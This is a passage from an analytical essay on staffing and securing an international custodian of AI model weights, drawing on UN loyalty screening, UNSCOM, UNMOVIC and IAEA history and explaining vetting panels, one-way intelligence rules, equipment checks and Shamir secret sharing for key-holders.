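According to early State Department records, there were about 2,000 people to investigate in the UN and 1,500 in other international agencies. By August 1953, four employees had refused to fill in the form, and the department arranged to have them investigated anyway. The International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization (WHO) would not let the FBI interview their staff or see their files, so international organisations had some room to resist.

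American officials were careful to leave the final decision to the Secretary-General, at least on paper. Matthews pointed out that the UN would test for subversive activity, whereas Washington tested for loyalty, and that this difference would help reassure other governments about the UN's independence. In private the officials were more direct. Franklin (1953), in *Transmission of Information under Executive Orders 10422 and 10459*, recorded a meeting that August at which a State Department official, explaining the programme to the loyalty board, said that evidence of "extreme political activity" would help the Secretary-General get rid of undesirable Americans.

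Washington's advice had force because Congress could withhold money from the UN. Matthews warned that if the General Assembly blocked the removal of subversive Americans, Congress would probably withhold funds or make it illegal for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance. Delegations from eight countries, including Canada, France and India, had shown considerable reservations about the lawyers' advice. The State Department expected most governments to accept it only if they were convinced that American support for the UN depended on it.

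### The tribunal awards and the 1954 opinion

Twenty-one dismissed Americans took their cases to the Administrative Tribunal, which ruled on 21 August 1953. Eleven won, nine lost, and the Tribunal sent the editor's case back because an internal appeals board had handled it improperly. United Nations (1953), the Secretary-General's report on personnel policy, shows that the result depended almost entirely on the type of contract. Lie had terminated the permanent appointments of ten of the Americans, and all ten won, but only one of the ten on temporary appointments did.

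Apart from dismissal for misconduct, the staff regulations allowed the UN to end a permanent appointment only for unsatisfactory service, ill health or the abolition of the post. The Tribunal did not accept that invoking the Fifth Amendment met any of these conditions. It also held that belonging to a political party was not, by itself, a reason to dismiss someone. For temporary appointments, the regulations let the Secretary-General decide what was in the UN's interest, and the Tribunal would intervene only if he had an improper motive. The Tribunal said it had no power to decide whether an agreement between the Secretary-General and a member state was valid under the Charter.

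The Tribunal ordered the UN to take back four of the winners. Dag Hammarskjöld, who had by then replaced Lie, used his power under the Tribunal's statute to refuse, so the Tribunal awarded them money instead. Compensation for the eleven winners ranged from $4,730 to $40,000 and totalled $170,730. The Tribunal also awarded them salary up to the date of judgment and $300 each for legal costs. In September a Senate subcommittee began questioning the winners, and its chairman said it would find out how far American money was going to Communist agents.

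When Hammarskjöld asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay the awards, some members doubted that it had to pay. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which answered on 13 July 1954, by nine votes to three, that it had no right to refuse on any grounds. The Court's reasoning, summarised in the International Court of Justice's *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), ran as follows:

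- The Tribunal's statute described a real court whose judgments were final.
- The Secretary-General had signed the employment contracts on behalf of the whole UN, so a judgment on them bound the whole UN, including the Assembly.
- The Assembly's control of the budget did not entitle it to refuse to pay a debt that the UN legally owed.

The Court added that the Assembly could amend the statute to provide for review of awards, and the Assembly did so in 1955. According to a press report preserved in Papers Past, France, Britain and the Netherlands had argued for the winning side, while the United States and Greece had argued that the Assembly could block payment.

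The opinion protects staff from a member state that controls much of the budget and wants to punish them for winning their cases. It does not protect their jobs, since none of the four whom the Tribunal wanted reinstated went back. Hammarskjöld also weakened their colleagues' position by asking the Assembly for wider powers to end permanent appointments. He had concluded that the regulations were too restrictive, though he insisted that his proposals had nothing to do with any one country. A custodian should let its own tribunal order reinstatement, and its head should not be able to refuse. If the panel that vets staff still has doubts about someone, the custodian can give her an equivalent job away from the weights.

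### Thirty years of screening

After the dismissals of 1952, the screening programme led to few Americans losing jobs they already held. According to congressional testimony quoted in the US court ruling *Hinton v. Devine* (Troutman, 1986), only one person had been dismissed on loyalty grounds by 1963. But the witness added that "in many instances" international organisations had decided not to select someone because of information from the screening. The UN also kept Americans off its payroll until the investigations into them were complete.

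Applicants were easier to exclude than employees because they had no contract to defend. At the August 1953 meeting, the State Department official explained that if damaging information arrived early, the Secretary-General might choose someone else and the investigation could stop. The loyalty board therefore decided to pass on unfinished findings more freely for applicants than for employees. A rejected applicant might never learn of the accusation. The number of dismissals thus understates the programme's effect, and nobody seems to have counted the applicants who missed out on jobs because of it.

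Two people affected by the order eventually defeated it in court. David Ozonoff, a doctor, had gone through an FBI investigation in 1970 before the WHO would hire him for six months, and had to face another when he applied again. In 1984 an appeals court found that the order violated the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution because it counted vague things such as "advocacy of revolution" against applicants. Breyer (1984), in *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, rejected the argument that an advisory opinion did no harm, reasoning that an organisation would probably not hire someone whose government doubted his loyalty. The ruling covered only WHO applicants.

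William Hinton was an American farmer who had written several books on China. The US government, which screened Americans at international organisations for loyalty, cleared him in 1980, 1981 and 1982 to advise a UN grasslands project in Inner Mongolia. His next clearance took about twenty months, without explanation, and he lost the UN job for 1983 as a result. He returned to the same project that year as an employee of the Chinese government.

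Judge Troutman struck down the whole order in 1986. Government lawyers had argued, among other things, that without screening, an organisation might wrongly assume that someone like Hinton fairly represented American interests on a balanced team. They were treating an international civil servant as a national representative, which Article 100 is supposed to prevent. The judge also barred the government from advising any international organisation on the loyalty of any American citizen, as *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* reports.

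Staff from other countries can't count on similar protection from their courts. American courts ended the screening because it violated the rights of American citizens, but by then it had lasted 33 years, and the UN Charter had not stopped it. Citizens of a state with weaker courts would have only the custodian's own rules to rely on.

### Three existing ways to vet people

NATO relies mainly on clearance by the home state. Each member's national security authority investigates its own citizens and certifies that they may see classified material. This means NATO doesn't need its own investigators, and it suits an alliance whose members mostly fear the same outsiders. But a government can end a citizen's career at NATO by withdrawing the clearance, or place an agent there by granting one. The authority may also be compromised. Herman Simm, who had run the Estonian defence ministry's security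 department and was responsible for protecting NATO secrets, was a Russian spy, and an Estonian court convicted him in 2009.

In-house checks avoid this dependence. In his 1953 report, Hammarskjöld planned a review board with a chairman, three senior officials and one member nominated by the staff council. It would assess people before they received permanent posts and again every five years. A board like this can interview colleagues and check qualifications, but it can't search an intelligence service's files. Hammarskjöld's board was also designed to judge general competence and integrity, so it would probably miss a careful spy.

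An organisation can also abuse in-house checks on a government's behalf. In 1952, UN officials questioned the editor about the accuracy of a UN form, but they began because of his conduct before an American grand jury. An in-house panel needs protection from the organisation's head as well as from governments.

The IAEA lets inspected states refuse individual inspectors. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the Director General proposes an inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept. The state may object then or at any later time, and the Agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Agency's board. The later Additional Protocol treats three months of silence as acceptance.

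This lets a state keep out someone it suspects of spying without proof, which makes it more willing to admit the others. It also lets a state remove inspectors because they are effective. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who were experts in uranium enrichment. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had removed about a third of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He condemned the decision but conceded that the agreement formally allowed it.

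A custodian could offer a limited version of this right to members whose data centres it inspects. A state might refuse two inspectors a year without explanation, but would have to give the vetting panel evidence for any further refusal. It should have to object before an inspector's first visit, or show that something has changed since then. No state should have this right over staff at the vault, because every depositor could then choose who guards its rivals' models.

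### What a government can do to its own citizens

A government can still put pressure on an employee who has passed a fair vetting process. Tavadian describes the aim of independence as ensuring that officials have "nothing to lose by doing what is right", but no organisation of any size can fully achieve this. The table lists the main forms of pressure and the best available protection against each. Most of the protections are inferences from existing practice.

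| Lever | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs after the custodian | A year's pay after leaving | The rest of her career |
| State pension | The custodian's own pension fund, with transfers from national schemes where possible | Rights that national law does not let her transfer |
| Passport | Travel documents from the custodian and guaranteed residence in the host country | Her ability to go home |
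| Residence permit or visa | A duty on the host country to admit all staff | Delays |
| Income tax | Exemption, or a refund by the custodian | Little |
| Prosecution | Functional immunity | Arrest while visiting home; no reliable protection |
| Family | Help for a partner and children to move | Parents, siblings and friends at home; no protection |
| Laws that compel help to intelligence services | A treaty exemption written into national law | Secret orders; no reliable protection |

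The country that hosts the headquarters can also put pressure on foreign staff. Under an American law that came into force in December 1952, foreign UN staff who wanted to remain permanent residents of the United States had to waive certain privileges. On 1 October 1953 this affected 461 of the 1,755 foreigners at headquarters. They kept their immunity for official acts, but the United States could now tax their UN salaries. Hammarskjöld proposed that the UN refund the tax, at an estimated cost of $360,000 in the first full year. A later dispute before the United Nations Administrative Tribunal included the argument that letting a member state tax staff incomes would necessarily impair the Secretariat's independence. Refunds deal with most of that problem, but the organisation has to pay for them.

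Functional immunity protects staff from national courts for their official acts, and the organisation can waive it. Tavadian argues that the head of the organisation must decide whether an act was official, because a government could otherwise call any act it disliked private. The protection is weakest inside the home state. Polish authorities arrested Alicja Wesołowska, a UN employee, when she visited Poland in 1979, and a court sentenced her to seven years for espionage. Despite UN protests, she stayed in prison until 1984.

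In the 1980s Romania used travel restrictions to stop Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert writing a report for a UN human rights body, from going to Geneva. In December 1989 the International Court of Justice held that his UN immunities applied even against his own country. He became free to travel only because a revolution overthrew the Romanian government days later. Travel papers from a custodian would help staff who were already abroad, but not those whose governments refused to let them leave.

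Laws that compel people to help their government are the hardest form of pressure to counter. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. American surveillance law can compel communications companies to assist and to keep their assistance secret. Members could promise to exempt the custodian's staff from all such laws, which would give an honest employee an exemption to cite when refusing. But other members could not check whether a government had kept its promise, since such orders are normally secret and the recipient may be too frightened to report one.

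A custodian can't prevent governments from putting pressure on staff through their families by rejecting applicants with close relatives in hostile states, as national facilities do, because nearly all its staff have close relatives in a country with an interest in the weights. Hiring only people with no family would exclude many good candidates and give little protection against those who serve their governments willingly. The custodian has to assume that a government can coerce some of its staff, and limit what the government can gain by coercing any one of them.

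### A vetting procedure for a custodian

None of the existing models would work for a custodian on its own, but it could combine parts of them. It would collect facts from several governments and let its own panel decide what they meant. For posts close to the weights, the procedure might run like this:

1. The applicant discloses her jobs, finances, close relatives in government and past dealings with intelligence services. The custodian's security staff check what they can.
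2. Four governments search their files within 60 days. They are her home state, a state where she has lived or worked abroad, and two members drawn by lot, at least one of them from outside her home state's alliances. If she has never lived abroad, the custodian draws a third member.
3. Each government reports facts, with evidence, and gives no verdict on whether she should get the job. A government that misses the deadline loses its say. If fewer than two reply, the custodian draws replacements.
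4. The applicant has 30 days to answer any allegation. If a government will not let her see one, the panel may investigate it but may count it only if it finds independent confirmation.
5. A panel of five people of different nationalities, none of them hers, decides within another 30 days. Four must vote to approve her. She receives written reasons and can appeal to the custodian's tribunal.

Vetting takes about four months after the candidate makes her disclosures, if enough governments reply on time. No single government can block her, because its silence does not count against her and one panel member cannot outvote the other four. Two panel members from allied countries could block her together, so the custodian should avoid seating close allies on the same panel. The four-vote rule will sometimes exclude a good candidate, but this is acceptable for posts where one bad appointment could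 lead to a theft.

The panel should ask only about conduct that bears on the job, such as hidden payments, false statements, past leaks or continuing obligations to a government. It should not ask about loyalty to a country or about political opinions. The American order shows how a vague test lets officials treat unpopular views as a security risk.

In a hypothetical case, an encryption engineer's home state refuses to clear her, saying only that she is "not recommended on security grounds". The panel asks for facts, and the government answers that she has attended opposition rallies and that her brother has left the country, neither of which is a ground for rejection. The state where she took her doctorate finds nothing, and neither does the first member drawn by lot. The second member drawn reports an unpaid debt of $80,000, but she shows that it is a disputed mortgage she had already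 disclosed. The panel approves her by four votes to one, and the custodian helps her obtain residence in the host country before her government hears of the decision.

The result changes if the home state sends bank records showing regular payments from a company she left out of her disclosure. She says they were consulting fees, but the panel finds that the company has no other business and that a third country's intelligence service has used it before. The panel rejects her. Her home state may have had selfish reasons for sending the records, but the panel could check the records, and she had a chance to explain the payments.

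The panel should judge a candidate only on the evidence. It should not count her home state's refusal to clear her in her favour, because an intelligence service might refuse to clear its own agent to make her look independent. It should not give her credit for an enthusiastic recommendation either.

The procedure has two serious weaknesses. Governments will often withhold their best information because sharing it could expose a source, so many replies will contain little. Several intelligence services also learn from each request who might soon be working near the weights, which is useful to anyone looking for people to recruit. The custodian can hide which post an applicant is being considered for and send all the names on a shortlist together, but this reduces the danger only slightly. Vetting will catch careless applicants and some dishonest ones, but it is least likely to catch a person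 with a clean record whose own government recruited her.

Governments could also misuse the procedure against people already in post. A state that wanted to stall a release might accuse a key-holder of spying the day before it was due. If every accusation led to suspension, the state would gain the veto it lacks under the hiring rules. Two panel members of different nationalities should therefore have to see evidence before the custodian suspends anyone, and a trained substitute of a third nationality should be ready to take over. A suspended employee should keep her full pay and return after 60 days unless the panel has found something against her. These safeguards would let the release go ahead, though her government could still ruin her career at home.

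## Handling intelligence and equipment that governments supply

Besides help with vetting, a custodian will want governments to give it warnings of planned thefts, evidence about current staff and advice on suspicious hardware. UNSCOM needed similar help, and accepting it gave American intelligence access to its operations.

In 1990, before the Gulf War, Iraq held American hostages at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre to deter bombing. After the hostages came home, American laboratories found particles on their clothes which showed that Iraq was enriching uranium. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, told the Yale-UN Oral History (2000) that the Americans therefore knew about the enrichment a little before his inspectors did. The IAEA had been checking the nuclear fuel Iraq declared, but Iraq had not declared the enrichment programme.

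A custodian would likewise be unable to see anything outside its own sites. It could study its alarms and logs, but it couldn't intercept a foreign agency's messages about a planned break-in or discover that a guard has a second bank account abroad. Intelligence services can sometimes do both. Some of them also hide devices in electronics, so they know a lot about how it is done.

The intelligence services best able to protect the weights are also among those best able to steal them. A member state that supplies most of the custodian's warnings gains influence over it without making any threat. If the warnings stop after that state loses a vote, the custodian can't tell whether the danger has passed or the state is punishing it.

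### The one-way rule

The Security Council originally made UNSCOM the recipient of governments' intelligence on Iraq. UNSCOM used this intelligence to choose sites, including the nuclear sites that the IAEA then inspected. Blix told a Yale interviewer that governments gradually began to brief IAEA staff in Vienna as well. UNSCOM could deal with any intelligence service, so its cooperation with Israel broke no rule.

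The Amorim panel, which reviewed the inspections in March 1999, wanted tighter limits. It recommended judging all information strictly on its credibility and relevance to the mandate, and said the relationship with intelligence providers "should be one-way only", although some dialogue might be needed to clarify and refine assessments. The panel also asked for clear procedures for receiving, storing and sharing sensitive material, partly because governments would supply more to an organisation that could keep it confidential.

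Blix's plan for UNMOVIC, published as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), provided for an Office for Outside Information, which would be the only entry point for governments' intelligence apart from the chairman. The official in charge would assess each item critically, then share sensitive material only with the chairman and the people he named, mainly staff who needed it for their work. The plan applied the same need-to-know principle to the central database and to plans for inspections.

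The plan repeated that intelligence must flow one way only, but it allowed slightly more discussion between staff and providers than the panel had. Staff could ask for clarification and could also tell providers what would particularly interest UNMOVIC. Governments could not expect intelligence in return, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the report of Britain's official Iraq war inquiry.

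Blix promised in the Yale interview that intelligence would no longer be "flowing in various corners". He also gave up Gateway, the American-controlled office in Bahrain, and UNMOVIC's teams travelled through Cyprus instead.

The rule was looser in practice. Blix later recalled that UNMOVIC had probably told providers whether their tips had led to anything. Read strictly, the rule required them to wait for his public reports to the Security Council, but he thought some flexibility was reasonable. He had a point, because a service that never hears the result can't learn that its source is unreliable. But telling a government that inspectors found nothing at a site also gives it intelligence, because it then knows to look elsewhere.

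### What the rule fails to stop

Even a custodian that only receives intelligence gives information away through the questions it asks. Suppose it asks a friendly intelligence service whether a certain engineer has met a certain diplomat. The service now knows that the engineer works near the weights and that the custodian suspects her but has no proof. If she is innocent but unhappy about the investigation, the service may also have found someone to recruit.

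A government that supplies intelligence can learn from how the custodian reacts to it, even if the custodian never asks a question. The government could invent a plot against one of the storage sites, then watch which guards move and how long the response takes. Something similar happened by accident in Iraq, where British defence intelligence believed the Iraqis had noticed which inspections followed tips and tightened their concealment.

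Governments may also learn what inspectors have found in other ways. Shortly before the 2003 invasion, American officials complained to Blix that his inspectors had found drones and a device for spreading chemicals and had not reported them. His staff told him they were already examining these items and did not think they were significant. Blix did not explain how the American officials had learned about the items.

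The rule also can't make a provider candid. Governments suggested about 100 sites to UNMOVIC, which had time to visit about 30. Inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction on these visits, although some visits led to documents or illegally imported items. The providers may simply have been wrong, since Iraq no longer had the weapons they were looking for.

Still, some providers had a strong interest in the outcome. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain gave UNMOVIC about 30 pieces of intelligence on 19 sites. In February 2003 the office of Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, sent Downing Street an update on "our inspections". The office wanted to keep going in the expectation of "a find or a solid refusal of entry". Either would have strengthened the case against Iraq. This doesn't show that Britain slanted its intelligence. The Inquiry also records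 that the Foreign Office advised Tony Blair, before he met Blix in November 2002, that Britain did not want to compromise UNMOVIC's credibility as an independent organisation. But a British official who hoped for a refusal of entry lacked the impartiality expected of an international civil servant.

The best case for accepting intelligence comes from the same update, which credited British tips with two of the three finds UNMOVIC had made in more than 550 inspections. UNMOVIC had examined at most nine of the sites Britain had named, so inspections based on the tips were far more productive than ordinary ones, even though the finds were minor.

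Blix tried to use intelligence from governments without accepting their interpretation of it. On 14 February 2003 he told the Security Council that inspectors needed intelligence in a closed society like Iraq, but had to analyse it critically. Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, had presented two satellite pictures as evidence that Iraq was clearing out a munitions depot. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix pointed out in the same speech that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. UNMOVIC could dispute the American interpretation because it had its own image analysts. It also received pictures from France and bought others commercially, which UNSCOM had been unable to do in the 1990s.

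A strictly one-way flow of intelligence would have ruled out UNSCOM's scanner missions, which relied on three governments to decode the recordings. An organisation that follows this rule has to pay for its own analysts or accept that it will know less.

Hidden hardware defeats the rule. The antennas that American technicians reportedly concealed in UNSCOM's video relays sent information out without anyone at UNSCOM answering a question, attending a briefing or knowing about it.

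### Iran's charges against the IAEA

The IAEA never used Gateway, and Blix said the agency would not have tolerated inspectors who also worked for an intelligence service if it had known of any. Iran nevertheless accuses the IAEA of much the same thing Iraq accused UNSCOM of.

Iran was already making this complaint in October 2021, when Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for its atomic energy organisation, said that the release of Iran's confidential information had become routine at the IAEA and that certain countries were behind it. *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021), a report by the Iranian state news agency IRNA, cited Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute in support. Kamalvandi threatened to review Iran's dealings with the IAEA, but said that activities under Iran's safeguards agreement would continue.

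Article VII.F does not fit the complaint well. It binds the agency's staff to secrecy but requires member states only to respect the staff's independence. A diplomat who hands a confidential report to a journalist does not violate it. The staff also have to report to member states, so they can't keep everything they know about Iran from the governments Iran distrusts.

Confidential reports do leak. On 13 November 2026 the agency circulated one on Iran to its member states. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted from it the same day. In June, AFP had reported seeing another, in a story Space War carried as *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. It isn't publicly known who passed the reports on, and it could have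 been any delegation that received them or someone at the agency.

The more serious charge is that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, gives secrets to Iran's enemies. Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the Russian broadcaster RT in early November 2026 that Grossi had "in effect, become one of our enemies" and was relaying information to them. The quotation comes from *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), a report by Cuba's state news agency, Prensa Latina. In the remarks quoted there, Eslami did not name a document or a recipient. The IAEA did not respond immediately.

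Iran's enemies plainly know a great deal about the country, but they have sources other than the agency. A Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul* reported that Israeli operatives inside Iran helped to target air defences and senior commanders in June 2025. According to the leaked November report, the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan, so it can't have disclosed that location. The agency could still have passed on other secrets. UNSCOM's history is a reason to take such charges seriously, but Eslami's remains unproven.

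The agency's replies in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about access. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant it, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In its November report, the agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" and said that inspectors could return at short notice. These are reasonable replies to a state that is refusing inspections, but they don't address whether information has leaked.

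Iran has kept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The agency's only inspections in Iran in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA has also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which it should check every month under its guidelines.

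The leaks probably explain little of this. Iran told the agency that talks about inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening new attacks. On 29 November Eslami added that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. The confidentiality complaint, which the agency can't easily disprove, gives Iran another reason to refuse inspections.

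Iran's latest letter also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's activities must stay confidential. Such a reward could tempt an inspector as well as an Iranian engineer, so the treaty's ban on paying a custodian's staff for secrets should also cover public rewards.

### Rules for dealing with intelligence services

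A custodian could adopt UNMOVIC's single office and one-way rule, but it would need to add several safeguards. Those proposed here are inferred from the experience of these three inspectorates.

Two employees of different nationalities should attend every meeting with an intelligence service, including those the head of the custodian attends. UNMOVIC's plan left the chairman as a second entry point for intelligence, and in 1998 the only people at UNSCOM who saw the American intercepts were Richard Butler and his American deputy.

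Within a day, the two employees should log who was present, what the service told them, what they asked and anything else the service could have learned from them. They should send a copy to an auditor who works for the oversight board, not the head. Services will object to a written record of their secrets, so the employees can describe what they received in general terms, but they should record in full everything they disclosed.

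If a member later accused the custodian of helping its enemies, a reviewer acceptable to both could read the log. The review would be more convincing than the custodian's word, though it could not prove that no unrecorded meeting took place. Requiring employees to log such meetings would at least make secret ones easier to punish, because leaving one out would itself break a rule.

The custodian should expect anything it circulates to its members to leak to the press. It can report to the board that a site passed its security test, but it should keep the details of any weakness at headquarters, where a few authorised delegates can read them under supervision.

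A warning from one government should be enough to justify minor precautions, such as extra guards or new access codes, but not a long delay to a release. The custodian might allow a delay of up to seven days on a single warning and require a second source for anything longer. The seven-day limit should apply to each release, not each warning, because otherwise a supplier state could block a rival's claim by reporting a new plot every month.

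American and British services share so much intelligence that both might be repeating the same informant, and neither is likely to say so. The custodian should therefore count close allies as one source unless they can show otherwise. Its own access records are a better check than asking a second government, and consulting them first also avoids revealing the custodian's concerns to that government.

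The custodian can hold unannounced drills at irregular intervals to make its reactions harder to interpret. An intelligence service that warns of an invented plot will then see guards moving and codes changing, but it won't know whether its warning caused this.

### Buying, checking and installing equipment

The Amorim panel also wanted independent procurement of monitoring technology and proper specifications for all equipment installed in Iraq, "including power units". It may have been so specific because the hidden antennas were in the news at the time. UNMOVIC's plan then made its own technical division responsible for installing and maintaining all the equipment, though UNMOVIC would still obtain some of it with governments' help.

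A custodian can buy its equipment independently only if its funding is independent too. Blix thought UNMOVIC's funding, a fixed 0.8% share of Iraq's oil revenue, was a vast improvement on UNSCOM's. A custodian without a reliable budget will find it hard to refuse a free alarm system from a rich member.

The custodian should buy equipment through ordinary dealers where it can, so that the manufacturer does not know who the customer is. It should also order more units than it needs and decide by lot which to dismantle and where to install the rest.

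Suppose the custodian buys 40 alarm controllers, opens 10 and puts 5 of the others in the vault. If someone has doctored 4 of the 40, the chance that all 4 escape inspection is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%, so inspectors have about a 70% chance of opening at least one. If only one unit is doctored, their chance of opening it falls to 25%, but it also has only a one-in-eight chance of ending up in the vault. These figures assume that inspectors recognise tampering, which they may not if someone has altered the inside of a chip.

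Laboratories in several states should inspect the equipment, because a laboratory that finds a flaw might keep quiet and let its own government exploit it. Each of the ten units could go to two laboratories in turn, in countries that are not close allies of each other or of the manufacturer's home state. The custodian should then destroy the units, so that no laboratory can plant a device in something that reaches the vault. The laboratories need to see the controllers but not the plan showing where they will go.

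The custodian's own engineers should install the equipment. If a supplier's technician has to come, two employees should stay with him throughout. Neither should be from his country, and at least one should understand the work well enough to recognize a suspicious part, such as an antenna. The technician should use the custodian's tools and leave behind any part he removes.

Some equipment will not fit these rules. To check that a deposited model works, staff must run it on advanced AI chips, which very few companies make. The custodian will have to depend on one of these companies, but it can keep the machines that contain the chips in a shielded room with no outside connection and destroy their storage on site when it replaces them.

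| UNSCOM channel | Step that would have met it | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts lent by governments, including the debriefings at Gateway | A single office for all contacts, and a log of each one | Private debriefings at home that nobody reported |
| Scanner missions | The one-way rule, with codebreakers on UNSCOM's own staff | UNSCOM might have failed to decode the traffic |
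| American monitoring from March 1998 | Equipment that UNSCOM bought and operated itself, and a second source to check the American extracts | The chairman might have waived the rules |
| Hidden antennas | Independent purchase, inspection by several states and no technicians working alone | A device too well hidden for inspectors to recognise |

The American monitoring of 1998 would have been the hardest to prevent, because UNSCOM's leaders wanted the help. The head of a custodian could easily be in the same position if, for example, a member offered to take over the alarms on the day of a break-in. The treaty should let the head accept emergency equipment for up to 30 days, with the custodian's own staff operating it, and require the oversight board's approval for anything longer. The member that supplied the equipment should have no vote on that approval.

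## Dividing control so that one disloyal employee is not enough

Vetting will miss some disloyal people, and inspections will miss some doctored equipment. A custodian should therefore arrange its work so that no single employee acting for a government can copy a model or stop a release. Ordinary working rules and some school algebra can achieve much of this, although they help less once a model is running.

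### Encryption, pairs and separate jobs

The custodian should encrypt every model it stores, which means scrambling the file with a secret number called a key. A storage engineer who copies a two-terabyte file cannot use it without the key. The custodian still has to protect the file, but its main concern is now the key, which is short enough to write on a card.

Under a two-person rule, nobody is ever alone with the key or the machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for AI companies, would require two authorised people to be present at all times wherever computers can reach the protected models, and two approvals for critical operations on the weights. It also repeats American government advice to rotate the pairs, which makes collusion harder.

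A company can pair any two employees it trusts, but a custodian should pair people of different nationalities. Suppose each employee has a 10% chance of working for a government. If those chances are independent, the chance that both members of a pair work for one is 1%. If both members come from the same state, and that state controls either all its nationals or none, the chance is still 10%.

The custodian should also separate duties. Storage engineers can reach the encrypted file but not the key, while key-holders can rebuild the key but have no access to the storage room. Assessors decide whether the conditions for a release are met and do not store or unlock anything. A government would then need people in at least two departments to steal a model.

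If two people must both approve a release, either can block it. This weakness matters more to a custodian than to a company. Requiring a third or fourth approver makes theft harder but gives more people a veto.

### Shamir's secret sharing

A threshold scheme avoids that problem by splitting a secret among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k learn nothing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine people with a threshold of five would need 126 locks, and each person would carry 70 keys.

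Shamir's scheme uses algebra instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine one curve whose equation has powers of x up to k − 1. The secret is the height of the curve at x = 0, and each holder receives the height at one other point.

Here is a small example with five holders, any three of whom can recover the secret number 13:

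1. Choose a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders, such as 17. From now on, divide every result by 17 and keep only the remainder.
2. Choose two random numbers from 0 to 16, say 4 and 2, and write the curve q(x) = 13 + 4x + 2x².
3. Calculate a share for each holder. The curve gives 19, 29, 43, 61 and 83 at x = 1 to 5, which leave remainders of 2, 12, 9, 10 and 15. Hand these out and destroy the curve.
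4. To recover the secret, three holders pool their shares. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the formula for the height at zero is 3 × (first share) − 3 × (second share) + (third share). This gives 6 − 36 + 9 = −21, and adding 17 twice gives 13.

Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 conspire without a third. They know that the secret is 6 − 36 plus the third share, or 4 plus the third share after adding 34. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. All seventeen secrets remain equally likely, so the pair know no more about the secret than a stranger does, and a faster computer would not help them. Real keys work the same way with a much larger prime, about 78 digits long for a typical key.

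The custodian can issue new shares without changing the key by drawing a new random curve with the same height at zero. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so a key-holder who leaves with a copy of her share gives her government little. But five former holders who kept shares from the same issue could still rebuild the key. The custodian should therefore periodically re-encrypt its models with a new key and destroy the old encrypted copies.

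Shamir also pointed out that a company could give its president several key shares. A custodian should not do this for its head, because a head with three shares would need only two accomplices to reach a threshold of five.

A key-holder could also block a release while appearing to cooperate, by reporting a false share. If holder 3 in the example reports 8 when her share is 9, the formula gives the wrong answer, 12, and the other holders can't tell from the arithmetic who lied. Cryptographers have since designed schemes that check each share as its holder presents it, and a custodian should use one.

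### Nine key-holders from different states

Suppose a custodian has nine key-holders and any five can decrypt. Shamir recommended these proportions, with n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of holders and k the number needed to decrypt. The custodian can lose four shares and still unlock its models, and it takes five disloyal holders to rebuild the key without permission. Five holders can also block a release by refusing to take part, because only four willing holders remain.

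How safe this is depends on where the nine come from. Assume first that a government controls each holder with probability 0.1 and that the nine cases are independent. There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine, so the chance that exactly five are compromised is

126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ = 0.000827.

The chances of six, seven, eight or nine add 0.000064. The total is 0.00089, or about 0.09%.

Governments do not recruit at random, though. A state that can coerce one of its nationals can probably coerce another, so assume that each state controls all of its nationals, with probability 0.1, or none of them. Four states have two holders each and a fifth has one. Five shares can then fall into the wrong hands in two ways:

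- At least three of the four larger states act, with probability 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037.
- Exactly two of them act and so does the fifth state, with probability 6 × 0.1² × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.00486.

The total is 0.00856, or about 0.86%, nearly ten times the first figure.

If one state instead has four holders and five other states have one each, the large state needs only one of the other five. The probability that it acts with at least one of them is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.04095. All five small states could also act without it, but that adds only 0.000009. The total is about 4.1%, or one chance in 24.

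The average number of compromised holders is 0.9 in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how those holders cluster. Vetting might lower the average, but it can't undo the harm of giving one state four seats.

The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real probability. At 0.2, the three results would be about 2.0%, 5.8% and 13.5%, in the same order. The calculation covers only obtaining the key. Thieves would still need a copy of the encrypted file, which the key-holders should not be able to get if duties are separated.

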